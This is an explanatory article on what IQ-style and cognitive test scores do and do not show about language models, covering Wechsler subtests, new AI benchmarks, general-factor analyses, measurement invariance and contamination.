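In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 136 on a test scaled like an IQ test, which fewer than 1% of people would be expected to beat. The score measures how well the model did on one set of questions. It is a much weaker guide to what else the model can do, because a model can be near the top of the human range on one part of an IQ test and near the bottom on another. People's abilities are rarely so uneven, which is why psychologists can draw fairly broad conclusions from a person's score.

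### Ten models take the Wechsler test

In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024), Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues, mostly at Google, gave ten models most of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. The test's fourth edition has four parts: verbal comprehension (word meanings and general knowledge), working memory (digit span and mental arithmetic), perceptual reasoning (visual puzzles, including matrices) and processing speed (how quickly a person can search for symbols and copy them). Each part has its own score on the IQ scale, and a full IQ requires all four.

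The researchers turned the questions into prompts and kept most of the examiner's instructions, including "Listen". Some models replied to this that they were listening or could not hear. Two clinical psychologists scored the answers using the norms for people aged 25 to 29. Only the six models that accepted images took the perceptual part. One of its usual tasks requires moving physical blocks, so the researchers replaced it with a permitted task about balancing scales.

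| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 143 | 139 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini Nano | 89 | 95 | – |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 132 | 139 | – |
| Gemini Advanced | 134 | 150 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 141 | 145 | 52 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

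On working memory, nine of the ten models reached at least the 99.5th percentile. The exception was Gemini Nano, a small model designed to run on devices instead of in data centres. Of the six models tested on perceptual reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the 10th percentile and the other five were below the 1st.

No model got a full IQ, because the researchers saw no faithful way to test processing speed. A model's speed also depends on the computers that run it. GPT-4o was exceptional at two of the other three kinds of task and extremely poor at the third, but the average of its scores, (141 + 150 + 58) ÷ 3 = 116, would suggest someone a little above average at most things. The researchers' tables indicate that only about 0.2% of people in the reference sample had such a large gap between verbal and perceptual scores.

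Even within one part of the test, the scores can be hard to interpret. Gemini Nano got the highest possible score for general knowledge but scored at the 0.1st percentile for explaining how two things are alike. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and generally weaker model, beat both GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o on verbal comprehension because of its score for defining words.

Vocabulary tests give more credit for fuller definitions. According to Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*, defining "gadget" as a thing like a phone earns one point, and defining it as a small device for a specific task earns two. A large vocabulary is evidence of a person's general verbal ability because people work out the meaning of most words from what they read and hear. A model has trained on enormous amounts of text, probably including many dictionary definitions, so the same answer from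 a model is weaker evidence of that ability.

### Why digit span reaches its maximum

The Wechsler digit lists stop at nine digits forward and eight backward. All ten models, including Gemini Nano, repeated nine digits, as did 17.5% of people aged 25 to 29 in the reference sample. The models still scored at the 99.6th percentile for forward span, because the score counts every list repeated correctly, and few people repeat all the lists without a mistake.

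Nine of the models also got the highest possible score for digit span as a whole, which combines forward recall, backward recall and putting digits in order. The working memory score combines digit span with arithmetic, so these nine models' working memory scores differed only because of arithmetic. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo both scored 19 for digit span, but they scored 15 and 19 for arithmetic, which gave them working memory scores of 139 and 150.

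A score of 150 therefore shows only that the model reached the end of the test. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also acknowledge that models had an advantage on some tests because they could see the whole question while answering.

Gemini Nano's results are more informative because it failed some of the lists. It repeated nine digits but could reverse only three, a gap found in about 1% of people. It failed every question that required sorting a mix of letters and numbers. These results fit the explanation that copying a visible list is much easier for a model than rearranging it.

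### Longer lists and new puzzles

*Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) introduced the AIQ Benchmark to measure models that had outgrown the human test. It has 428 new questions in nine subtests. Each of the four memory subtests has 18 lists of 2 to 1,600 items. A score compares a model with a reference group of other models, not people, so it is not an IQ despite the benchmark's name.

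In the memory subtests, the model chooses from four answers instead of writing its own. Suppose it has to reverse 4, 7, 2, 9. It can reject any option that doesn't begin with 9, then look for mistakes in the rest. With hundreds of items this still requires careful comparison, since the wrong options differ only slightly from the right one. But the model never has to produce the reversed list, so the result is not a digit span.

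Guessing can also raise scores in this format. Gemini 1.5 Flash got 7 of the 18 reversal questions right (39%). A model that could solve three or four and guessed the rest would score about the same.

The table shows the accuracy of six Gemini models, from oldest on the left to newest on the right. In the balance-scale questions, for example, the model might be shown that two squares balance one triangle and have to choose what would balance four squares.

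| Subtest | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the same list | 67% | 72% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Recognise the reversed list | 39% | 56% | 67% | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Balance scales, text | 46% | 62% | 87% | 90% | 95% | 97% |
| Balance scales, pictures | 31% | 28% | 69% | 69% | 92% | 97% |
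| Complete a visual pattern | 29% | 36% | 53% | 62% | 84% | 80% |
| Find what is missing from a picture | 53% | 55% | 53% | 63% | 69% | 80% |

Across all nine subtests, Gemini 3.1 Pro's odds of answering correctly were 52 times those of Gemini 1.5 Flash, after adjusting for the difficulty of each question. An increase of that size would raise accuracy from 50% to 98%. The memory subtests are already too easy for the newest models. Gemini 3.0 Flash and 3.1 Pro both got every memory question right, even with lists of up to 1,600 items.

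### Do the results show a lasting visual limit?

In 2024, the Google team suggested that models might need separate, specialised architectures for visual processing. In the 2026 study, Galatzer-Levy and colleagues similarly describe the slower progress on visual tasks as a "fundamental architectural bottleneck" and suggest that larger models and more training data may not be enough to remove it.

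The balance-scale questions are a good test of this claim because the text and picture versions use the same kind of equations. Most of the matrix studies described earlier lacked such a close match. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 33 percentage points higher on the text version than on the picture version. The gap was 21 points for 2.5 Pro, 3 points for 3.0 Flash and zero for 3.1 Pro, the newest model, which got 38 of the 39 questions right in both versions.

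Models improved even on the subtest that provides the best evidence for a limit, identifying what is missing from a picture. Accuracy stayed between 53% and 55% for the first three models, then rose with each of the next three, to 80%. That matches 3.1 Pro's score for completing patterns, although the oldest model had scored 24 points lower on patterns than on missing objects. Progress was slower on missing objects partly because the scores started higher.

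The newest model still did worse on these two visual subtests than on any of the text subtests. But the benchmark has no human scores, so it's unclear whether 80% is poor by human standards. Some of the missing details are deliberately subtle, and people would probably overlook a few too.

The researchers also mention a simpler explanation, that the models had too little visual training data. The results fit this better than a fixed limit, though they can't settle the matter. Google keeps many details of its models private, so an architectural change could have contributed to the improvement. Even so, the improvement came as part of the ordinary development of one family of models.

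### What does an IQ of 136 mean?

Most reports of an AI's "IQ" come from Tracking AI, a website that regularly gives models two tests: a public online test from Mensa Norway and an unpublished one, so that models are less likely to have seen its questions in training. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) gives the July 2026 results for the unpublished test. Several versions of GPT-5.6 scored 136, Claude Fable 5 scored 130, and Claude Opus 4.8 and a smaller version of GPT-5.6 scored between about 117 and 123.

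Converting 136 to a percentile starts with its distance from the average:

z = (136 − 100) ÷ 15 = 2.4

On a bell curve, about one person in 122 would score higher than this score. 凤凰网's *GPT-5.6智商首破130天才线！比99%人类聪明* (2026) puts the share of people who reach 130 at about 1%, but the actual share is closer to 2.3%.

A percentile is only as accurate as the norms used to calculate it. Norms are least certain at the extremes, where there are few people to compare with. In the American Wechsler sample of 2,200 people, only about 18 should score above 136. A website's test also needs its own norms, since 30 right answers could be excellent on one set of questions and average on another.

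Mensa does not treat the public test as a full IQ test. Mensa International offers it for entertainment and does not accept the score for membership. Mensa Norway's *IQ testing* recommends it as practice for the supervised test.

The way Tracking AI presents the questions to models also affects their scores. Maxim Lott, who runs the site, described an early version of the method in *AIs ranked by IQ*, a post from March 2024. GPT-4 did too badly on the original picture questions to receive a score, but it scored 85 once Lott described the pictures in words. The descriptions gave it some of the information that people have to work out from the pictures themselves. Lott also compared each model with a million simulated test-takers who guessed at random, which is a useful check that a low score reflects more than luck.

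According to TaoDaily, the site later reported the average of each model's last seven runs. Averaging evens out random differences between runs, but it does not make up for having few questions.

The site's scores for models that work directly from pictures have risen sharply. Voronoi (2025) reported a score of 135 for OpenAI's o3 in June 2025, but only 63 for the image version of GPT-4o and 60 for Grok 3's. These results must have come from the public test, since no model had passed 130 on the unpublished one. By July 2026, the image versions of GPT-5.6 scored 136 on the unpublished test, the same as the text versions. This agrees with the AIQ results, in which the newest Gemini model solved balance-scale questions equally well as text and as images.

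Models score higher on the public test than on the unpublished one. In 2024, after OpenAI released o1, Lott predicted that AIs would start "breaking 140 IQ in 2026", according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*. By July 2026, models had passed 140 on the public test, according to 凤凰网, but the best score on the unpublished test was 136. Contamination may explain part of the difference, but the tests may also differ in difficulty or in how they convert right answers to IQ points.

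If the norms for the unpublished test are accurate, GPT-5.6 did better on its pattern and logic puzzles than about 99% of people would. That is an impressive result on puzzles the model had probably not seen before, but it does not show that GPT-5.6 is more intelligent than 99% of people. Psychologists can expect a person who scores 136 to do better than average on many other tests, but researchers have to check each of those other abilities separately in a model.

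Tests of newer models show what a single score can leave out. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, which is not on the IQ scale. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports the highest overall score, 166, for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. But on software engineering alone, Claude Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164.

A high overall score does not guarantee good practical work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's general index. Many people with high IQs might not meet that standard either.

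### One estimated IQ, very uneven answers

An older study shows how an average IQ can hide complete failures. *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026) describes the study, in which the computer scientist Sherif Abdelkarim and colleagues gave 18 models a set of IQ tests first published in 1996, with 14 sections of verbal, numerical and visual questions. The models included GPT-4 and others of its generation, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

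The smallest models, with about 7 billion parameters, had estimated IQs of 89 to 110, and the largest had 111 to 131. The best models reached about 125 on the text questions and 103 on the visual ones. Yet every model got every question wrong when asked to count shapes hidden in a larger pattern, and none found the missing number in more than 20% of the number sequences. A person with a visual IQ of 103 would normally be about average at visual tasks and wouldn't be expected to fail an entire type of question.

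The researchers suggest that the models struggled with missing numbers because they lacked temporary memory for multi-step calculations. The numbers in the question stayed in the context window, so any lack of memory was more likely to affect intermediate results, which later reasoning models can write down.

The estimated IQ also changed with the model's instructions. Microsoft's Bing Chat had creative, precise and balanced modes, which used the same model with different hidden instructions. The creative mode scored highest, at up to 132, and the balanced mode scored lowest. The researchers also had some models criticise other models' answers before those models tried again. A large model's criticism improved a small model's score, but a small model's criticism made a large model do worse. The scores therefore measure a model together with its instructions and any help it receives.

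### Do correlated scores mean a single ability?

IQ is useful for describing people partly because their scores on different tests are correlated. If models' scores were correlated for the same reason, a single number might summarise a model as well as it does a person. Models' scores on common benchmarks are strongly correlated, but the correlation has several possible explanations.

Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the results of 591 models on 12 tests. They collected the data in March 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The average correlation between two tests was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people. The researchers then used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden variables that could produce the correlations.

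They found a strong general factor. To calculate how much of the variation in scores it explains, they squared each test's correlation with the factor (λ) and took the average:

(λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ₁₂²) ÷ 12 = 7.87 ÷ 12 = 66%

In people, the general factor usually explains 40% to 50% of the variation in test scores. Haznitrama and colleagues also found a general factor in newer data on 156 models and ten benchmarks. It explained 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a correlation of more than 0.76 with it.

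These analyses show that a model that does well on one test usually does well on the others, but not that the tests depend on the same ability. Height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children aged 2 to 12 because both increase with age. Similarly, more computing power and training data could raise a model's scores on all the tests.

Suppose that two abilities have nothing in common except that both improve with the resources a developer spends on a model:

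score on test A = resources + skill A

score on test B = resources + skill B

The two skills are unrelated to each other and to resources. If the variance of resources is 3 and the variance of each skill is 1, the correlation between the tests is 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75. This is slightly higher than the average Ilić and Gignac found. Among models with the same resources, the correlation would be zero.

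Their data partly support this explanation. Parameter count had a correlation of 0.54 with the general factor, so size alone could account for more than a quarter of the variation. Most of the improvement came below about 10 billion parameters. The researchers had too little information about training data to test its effect, so they could not tell how much of the general factor would remain after accounting for a developer's total investment.

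The choice of tests may also have raised the correlations. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exams, so a model that handled its format badly would lose points on all nine. None of the tests measured memory span or used pictures. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that this narrow selection may have made the general factor look stronger. They also point out that benchmarks can have thousands of questions, so their scores can be more reliable and correlate more strongly than scores from short human tests.

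Many of the models were probably also related. The researchers started with 3,862 models and removed those that seemed too similar, judging mainly by their scores, names and sizes. But developers often adapt an existing model and rename it, so two models that remained could still share most of their training. The correlations may therefore reflect differences between a limited number of model families. The researchers got similar results with larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models, but those samples included even more closely related models.

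The tests also did not group together as psychologists would expect. Ilić and Gignac used a standard theory of human abilities to sort them into groups for fluid reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge, but their model with these four groups did not fit the data. HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a story, was in the fluid reasoning group. It had a correlation of 0.95 with a reading test but only 0.45 with a mathematics test in its own group.

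Psychologists developed categories of human ability by studying which abilities vary together in people. A category that is useful for people may combine skills that are unrelated in models, or separate skills that depend on the same training. This is a problem for any attempt to replace a single IQ with a score for each category, though separate scores would at least show that GPT-4o was much better at verbal tasks than visual ones.

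Low scores in one area don't rule out a general factor either. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues concluded from the models' much lower perceptual reasoning scores in the Wechsler study that the usual positive correlations disappear when that part of the test is included. But a correlation depends on whether the same models do relatively well on both parts, not on whether the average scores are similar. For the six models that took all three parts, the scores in the table above give a correlation of 0.49 between perceptual reasoning and verbal comprehension, and −0.08 between perceptual reasoning and working memory. Neither figure is reliable, because there are only six models and many scores are at the top or bottom of the scale.

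The results from NeuroCognition are similarly uncertain. Models' average scores on its tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their average scores on 11 general benchmarks, while picture matrices alone had a correlation of 0.09, so visual reasoning may not belong to the general factor in these models. But with only ten models, the 95% confidence interval for the lower correlation runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible.

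Experiments on individual models can provide better evidence of a shared ability than correlations across models. Researchers could train a model on one kind of task and see whether it improves at another, or disable part of the model and see whether it gets worse at both. Veitsman and colleagues disabled attention heads and found that forward and backward copying depend largely on separate parts of a model, even though a test designed for people would count both towards a single digit span score.

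## When can a model's score be compared with a person's?

A digit span test adds up scores on forward and backward lists because people who do well on one usually do well on the other. If this isn't true of language models, a person and a model with the same total may be good at different things. Comparing their abilities requires measurement invariance, which means that test-takers of equal ability have the same expected score whichever group they belong to. The main studies of digit span and matrices in language models have not shown that this condition holds. Some of them support a narrower comparison of how well people and a model did on the same items.

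### Same total, different abilities

Measurement invariance can be written as

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

A model's score can be compared with a person's only if a model and a person of equal ability would be expected to score the same, on each item as well as on the whole test. The two groups can still have different average scores if their abilities differ.

Suppose a person and a model take a memory test with six items:

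| Item | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat 5 digits | Right | Right |
| Repeat 7 digits | Right | Right |
| Repeat 9 digits | Wrong | Right |
| Reverse 3 digits | Right | Right |
| Reverse 5 digits | Right | Wrong |
| Reverse 7 digits | Wrong | Wrong |
| Total | 4 | 4 |

Now suppose that 10% of people with a total of 4 can repeat nine digits and 85% can reverse five, while for models with the same total the figures are 100% and 5%. If the total is a good measure of ability, then

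P(repeats 9 digits | total of 4, person) = 0.10

P(repeats 9 digits | total of 4, model) = 1.00

The two probabilities should be equal but are not, so the test is not invariant. The total also doesn't reliably predict what the model will do next. A person who scored 4 can almost certainly reverse four digits, but the model with the same score might fail. Real models can be just as uneven, as Gemini Nano was on the Wechsler digit lists.

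### How researchers test for invariance

Researchers usually start from a simple equation, which Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply to language models:

score on item i = αᵢ + λᵢ × ability + error

Here α is the expected score of a test-taker whose ability is zero on the chosen scale, and λ, the factor loading, is how much the expected score rises with each unit of ability. Suppose α is 10 and λ is 2 for people. Ignoring error, a score of 14 means an ability of (14 − 10) ÷ 2 = 2. If models score two points higher than people of equal ability because they can see the digits while answering, their α is 12, and the same score means an ability of (14 − 12) ÷ 2 = 1. If their α is 10 but their λ is 4, a score of 14 also means an ability of 1.

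In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers estimate the loadings and intercepts (α) separately for each group and check whether they differ by more than chance would explain. If only the loadings match, the test has metric invariance, a weaker form of measurement invariance in which one group can still score higher than another at the same level of ability. Comparing average scores requires the intercepts to match too.

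The method works only when scores vary. Every model Wang and colleagues tested reached the maximum forward span, so the results can't show whether forward span measures the same thing in models as in people.

Testing for invariance also requires many test-takers. Hou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.32 between digit span and n-back scores in 345 people, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.41. Their 54 models came from only 23 families. With 23 independent test-takers, the interval around the same correlation would run from about −0.11 to 0.65. A study that small could easily miss a real difference between people and models, so finding no significant difference would not show invariance.

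Related models add less information than their number suggests. A standard formula for the effective size of a sample made up of similar groups is

effective number = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

where n is the number of models, m is the number in each family and r is the correlation between members of a family. With 40 models in five families of eight and r = 0.8, the effective number is 40 ÷ 6.6, or about six. Sühr and colleagues point out that a popular leaderboard on Hugging Face listed about 4,500 models, many of them adapted from very few originals.

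It is also unclear what population the models should represent, or what counts as one test-taker. Some researchers treat each model as an individual. Others ask one model to play many characters and treat the characters as a sample of people, so their results depend on the characters they choose.

Even a single model can provide some evidence about invariance, because if invariance holds, the items people find hard should also be hard for a model of similar ability. This was only partly true of GPT-3 on the digit matrices of Webb and colleagues. Chance errors could explain some of the mismatch, but probably not why progressions lowered GPT-3's score so much more than the students' scores.

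Hou and colleagues come closest to testing invariance for memory tasks. The correlation between digit span and n-back scores was 0.08 in their models, compared with 0.32 in people. Digit span correlated more strongly with the Stroop test in models (0.44), although the two were almost unrelated in a second group of people (0.06). These results are a reason not to treat digit span and n-back as two measures of one working memory in models. But no people took the text versions of the tests, so the differences could come partly from how the researchers adapted them.

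### Should researchers stop giving human tests to models?

Sühr and colleagues compare giving a language model an IQ or personality test to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. A reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died. Psychologists choose and score test items using data from a particular population, and even a good test may not work for other groups. The SAT, an American college entrance exam, would be a poor test for young children.

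The values of α and λ may differ for models. Even if they were the same, the human trait might not exist in models. Psychologists define personality by differences in how people think, feel and behave, and a model may have nothing that corresponds to some of these differences.

A model's average score can look human even when its answers contradict each other. Personality questionnaires often include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", with answers from 1 to 5. The second statement is scored in reverse, so a model that answers 4 to both gets 4 for the first and 6 − 4 = 2 for the second. Its average is 3, close to the human averages of 2.89 to 3.66 in one reference sample. Sühr and colleagues report that some models answer this way.

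They also warn that high scores on human exams encourage people to trust models too much. They give the example of three lawyers whom a Wyoming judge sanctioned for citing cases that AI had invented. But they don't show that exam scores led the lawyers to trust the AI, so the case is better evidence that misplaced trust is dangerous than that exam scores cause it.

Sühr and colleagues want tests built for AI instead. *ADeLe*, a method from 2026, is a step toward this. It rates tasks on 18 scales by how much they require abilities such as attention and reasoning, then uses a model's results on rated tasks to predict its performance on new ones, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study adopts model to predict how AI will perform on unseen tasks*. But new tests don't remove the sampling problem. Sühr and colleagues list the lack of a clear population of models, and the speed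 at which models change, as open questions.

In *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology*, Ivanova (2023) argues for careful use of these tests and asks what a researcher may conclude from a model's answers, leaving aside whether a machine can have mental capacities. The paper's 14 recommendations include testing people and models under similar conditions by default, looking for shortcuts, comparing errors and using several tests of the same ability. Success on 20 logic tests with different content and formats is much better evidence of logical reasoning than success on one.

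Both papers reject the assumption that a model with a human-level score solved the test as a person would. They differ on whether good controls are enough to make human tests worth using, which depends on what the score is used to claim. Controls and varied items can show that a model can solve a certain kind of puzzle, and even that it does so more often than people, but not that it has as much fluid reasoning as a person with the same score. Sühr and colleagues are right that a claim about fluid reasoning needs evidence of invariance, but human tests can still be useful as experiments. Hu and Lewis, for example, used the n-back task to show that some models had misunderstood the task.

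### Mitchell's view: look at how the model got the answer

Melanie Mitchell, who worked with Lewis on the altered digit matrices, also favours methods from psychology. In Quanta Magazine's podcast *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (August 2026), she describes AI as an "alien" kind of intelligence and suggests studying it as psychologists study babies and animals, whose minds also can't be assumed to work like a human adult's.

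One of Mitchell's examples is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse failed when it couldn't see the questioner's face or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans was using small changes in people's expressions to tell when to stop. A similar check on an AI test found that a model that seemed good at answering questions about scientific diagrams could also answer them without the diagrams, because the wording of the questions revealed the answers.

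Mitchell also separates performance from competence. A student who has memorised a solution performs well without being competent, while a competent student may freeze in an exam and perform badly. Mitchell's essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes an experiment in which models showed both kinds of mismatch.

The experiment used ConceptARC, a set of puzzles like ARC's but simpler, each built around a basic idea such as "inside" or "horizontal". OpenAI's o3 and two other leading reasoning models had to complete a grid and state the rule. When the models got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. At these rates, if a model and a person each solved 80 of 100 puzzles, the model would have used the intended idea in about 56 and the person in about 72.

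In the text version, the models read each grid as an array of numbers, one for each colour, and some of their rules relied on these numbers. One Gemini rule used numerical properties of the colour codes, which people could not have done because they saw only colours. When given pictures, a model sometimes stated the right rule but drew the wrong grid because it had misjudged the grid's dimensions. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' grasp of the intended ideas when the grids were text and could understate it when they were pictures.

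A model's stated rule may not be the one it used. In this experiment, however, the stated rules almost always matched the grids the models produced, including the incorrect grids. The results come from leading models of 2025, and later models may rely less on such shortcuts.

### How contamination distorts a score

Contamination breaks measurement invariance because a model that has memorised an answer can get the item right whatever its ability. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 10 of the 30 puzzles in a test and can solve half of the other 20. It will score 10 + 10 = 20, the same as a person who has seen none of the puzzles before and can solve two-thirds of them.

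Ivanova distinguishes between a model that has seen the test's items and one that has trained on the same type of task. Mitchell adds a third possibility, "approximate retrieval", in which a model pieces together an answer from similar questions in its training data.

Practice on the same type of task matters particularly for matrices, because a few rules cover almost all of them. François Chollet, who created ARC, points out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that developers can work out the abstract form of the problems in an IQ test and write the solution into a program. Thomas Evans did this for geometric analogies in the 1960s. A model trained on thousands of generated matrices could likewise learn the usual rules without seeing an item from Raven's test.

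Digit span is much less vulnerable to memorisation. There are 10 million possible seven-digit lists, so memorising a few of them would hardly help with a random list. Practice at repeating and reversing lists could still raise a model's score.

### How to detect contamination

The most direct way to check whether a model has seen the test items is to search its training data for them. Researchers can do this only if the developer has released the data, and Ivanova concludes that it is essentially impossible for closed models. Ivanova therefore recommends prioritizing open models for basic research. Closed models are still worth testing for practical purposes, because people rely on them and they are often the most capable.

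Another method compares scores on published items with scores on new ones. The new items may simply be harder, so people should take both sets:

extra drop = (model's published score − model's new score) − (people's published score − people's new score)

If changing a test lowers a model's score from 90% to 70% and people's from 80% to 75%, the model's extra drop is 20 − 5 = 15 points. The model may have memorised answers, or it may depend on a familiar format. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank in digit matrices, GPT-4's extra drop was 38 points, but GPT-4 could have relied on the blank's usual position without having memorised any answers.

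Researchers can also remove information that a test-taker should need. Ivanova describes how this exposed flaws in the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of everyday knowledge. One item says that a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it's too small" and asks what is too small. In the matching item, "small" becomes "large", which changes the answer from the suitcase to the trophy.

By 2020, language models were getting more than 90% of Winograd schemas right. Yet they also scored above chance when researchers deleted the first half of the sentence, leaving only "because it's too small". A model can't work out from those words what "it" refers to, so something other than understanding the situation must have been raising its score. Some items also had easy word associations. In a sentence about a racecar passing a school bus, "fast" suggests the racecar. Researchers could check a matrix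 test in the same way, by showing a model the answer options without the matrix. That check would have revealed the flaw in RAVEN's options.

### What new items do and don't fix

Newly written items can't have been in an existing model's training data, but the model may have been trained on similar items. Once the new items are public, later models may be trained on them.

Generated items also need checking. To make WinoGrande, a larger successor to the Winograd test, researchers paid people online to write thousands of items and filtered out many that models could solve by association. Models did much worse on WinoGrande than on the original test. But some items contained typing errors, and others depended on questionable assumptions, such as that someone who is good at maths is probably a professor. Ivanova adds that items written by a language model may resemble its training data or follow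 patterns that are especially easy for it.

Slightly rewording test items is a weak safeguard against contamination. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) rephrased questionnaire items with GPT-5, edited the results by hand and treated the new versions as a control for contamination. The new versions kept the meaning of the originals. Ivanova warns that changing "trophy" to "prize" may not be enough, because a model can still connect the new item to the old answer.

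### Do models have stable ability profiles?

Some researchers report a model's results as a profile, with one score for working memory, another for control and so on. Such a profile is useful only if tests with the same label measure something in common. *CogArena* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, July 2026), an earlier version of *CogBattery*, tested this by sorting 13 tasks into five groups based on psychological theory.

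In one experiment, researchers gave 12 models from six families prompts designed to help with particular groups of tasks. If working memory is a single ability in models, a prompt that supports it should raise scores on working memory tasks more than on other tasks. The prompts did help slightly more with the tasks they were meant for, but the result did not meet the criterion the researchers had set in advance, and no individual prompt had a clear effect once they corrected for the number of comparisons. In a second attempt with different wording, the advantage was even smaller and again did not meet the criterion.

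In the later version, Hou and colleagues used a different test on 54 models. They predicted how a family of models would do on each task from its results on the other 12. Adding information about how psychologists group the tasks reduced the prediction error by only 3%. This could be chance, since about 15% of all possible ways of sorting the tasks into groups of the same sizes did at least as well.

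To check that the test could detect real groups, the researchers also simulated models whose abilities were grouped about as strongly as people's. In 97 of 100 simulations, the correct groups beat at least 95% of the alternatives. The psychological groups did not reach that threshold with the real models, which is reasonable evidence against profiles based on these 13 tasks. This result doesn't rule out other groups of abilities or better tests of the same ones.

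Models' scores on different tasks rise together partly because of model size. *CogBattery* found that one general dimension explained 39% of the variation in scores and had a correlation of 0.80 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. After every task was adjusted for size, the share explained fell to 27%.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, shows why this matters for estimating abilities. Methods that psychologists developed for people ignore model size, so the "ability" they find can largely be size under another name. Methods that computer scientists use to predict scores from size ignore measurement error, so they can mistake quirks of particular tests for abilities. Kearns combined the two approaches:

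size → abilities → test scores, with some error

This statistical model fitted results from the Hugging Face leaderboard better than the psychologists' method, and it predicted scores on tests outside the original set better than the computer scientists' method. That makes it a better way to estimate what different tests of language models have in common. It doesn't put language models and people on the same scale, because the data contain no human scores.

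### Do scores predict what models do?

A test's scores should agree with how a model behaves outside the test if they are to support wider claims about the model. Jung and colleagues checked this by giving 17 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, questionnaires about sexism, racism and moral values, and then having them do related tasks. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white house-hunters, and gave advice on moral dilemmas.

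The models' questionnaire scores did not match their behaviour in the tasks. For sexism and racism, models with lower questionnaire scores tended to show more bias. Yet the questionnaires had seemed to work in other checks. Small changes in wording had little effect on the answers, although reversing the order of the options made some models much less consistent. Scores on different questionnaires were also related in the ways psychologists would expect from people.

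With 17 models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.48 in either direction to be distinguishable from zero, so the lack of agreement is better established than the reversal. These results are about attitudes and don't carry over directly to tests of ability. A model can deny a prejudice that still affects the letters it writes, but to pass a test of reversing digits it has to actually reverse them. Still, Jung and colleagues show that a test can give fairly consistent and plausible scores without predicting behaviour.

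Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *AI Psychometrics*. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Llama 3 a questionnaire about shopping recommendations on Amazon and found that the answers generally met the usual standards of validity. However, they started each run with a random answer to a random question and kept all the earlier answers in the context window, so a high rating for "enjoyable" could lead a model to give "interesting" a similar rating. The answers might therefore be consistent without reflecting any lasting opinion about shopping.

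Ability tests have produced some encouraging results. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (2025) found that models' scores on causal and logical reasoning correlated with their results on both ordinary benchmarks and interactive games. Scores for executive control and social skills correlated mainly with results on the games. The study covered only nine models, so the differences between these correlations are uncertain.

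### Do results hold when the test changes?

*Do Large Language Models Possess Human-like Cognitive Abilities* (Zhong, Song and Li, 2026) reviews 101 studies of creativity, memory, metacognition, reasoning, problem-solving, executive control and understanding of other minds. It excludes studies that relied on extra training, outside tools or elaborate prompts. It finds that leading models often came close to or beat human scores on standard tasks, but did much worse when the format or wording changed or when they had to keep updating information.

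The researchers also repeated parts of 14 studies with GPT-5.4. They chose 10 in which earlier models had done badly, to see whether the failures persisted, and four in which models had done well, to see whether small changes would affect their performance. This is a sensible way to update old results, but because the studies were chosen for their findings, they can't show how often published results hold up in general.

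The evidence from Zhong and colleagues suggests that success on the standard version of a task doesn't guarantee success on a variation. This is narrower than their own conclusion that models mostly simulate human behaviour through language and lack a stable, human-like cognitive system. Nor do models struggle with variations of every task. In the study by Long and colleagues, GPT-5.4 no longer had much trouble with a shuffled alphabet.

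### Which studies support a comparison?

To compare performance, researchers must give people and models the same items and the same information. They also need to check that the model is doing the intended task, and to use new or altered items so that memorised answers can't explain the result. Comparing errors helps to show whether equal scores come from similar strengths. To compare an ability, researchers also need evidence that the tests measure the same thing in models and people (invariance), including whether scores on different tests are related in the same way in both. They should also show that the score predicts how a model does on other tasks that require the ability.

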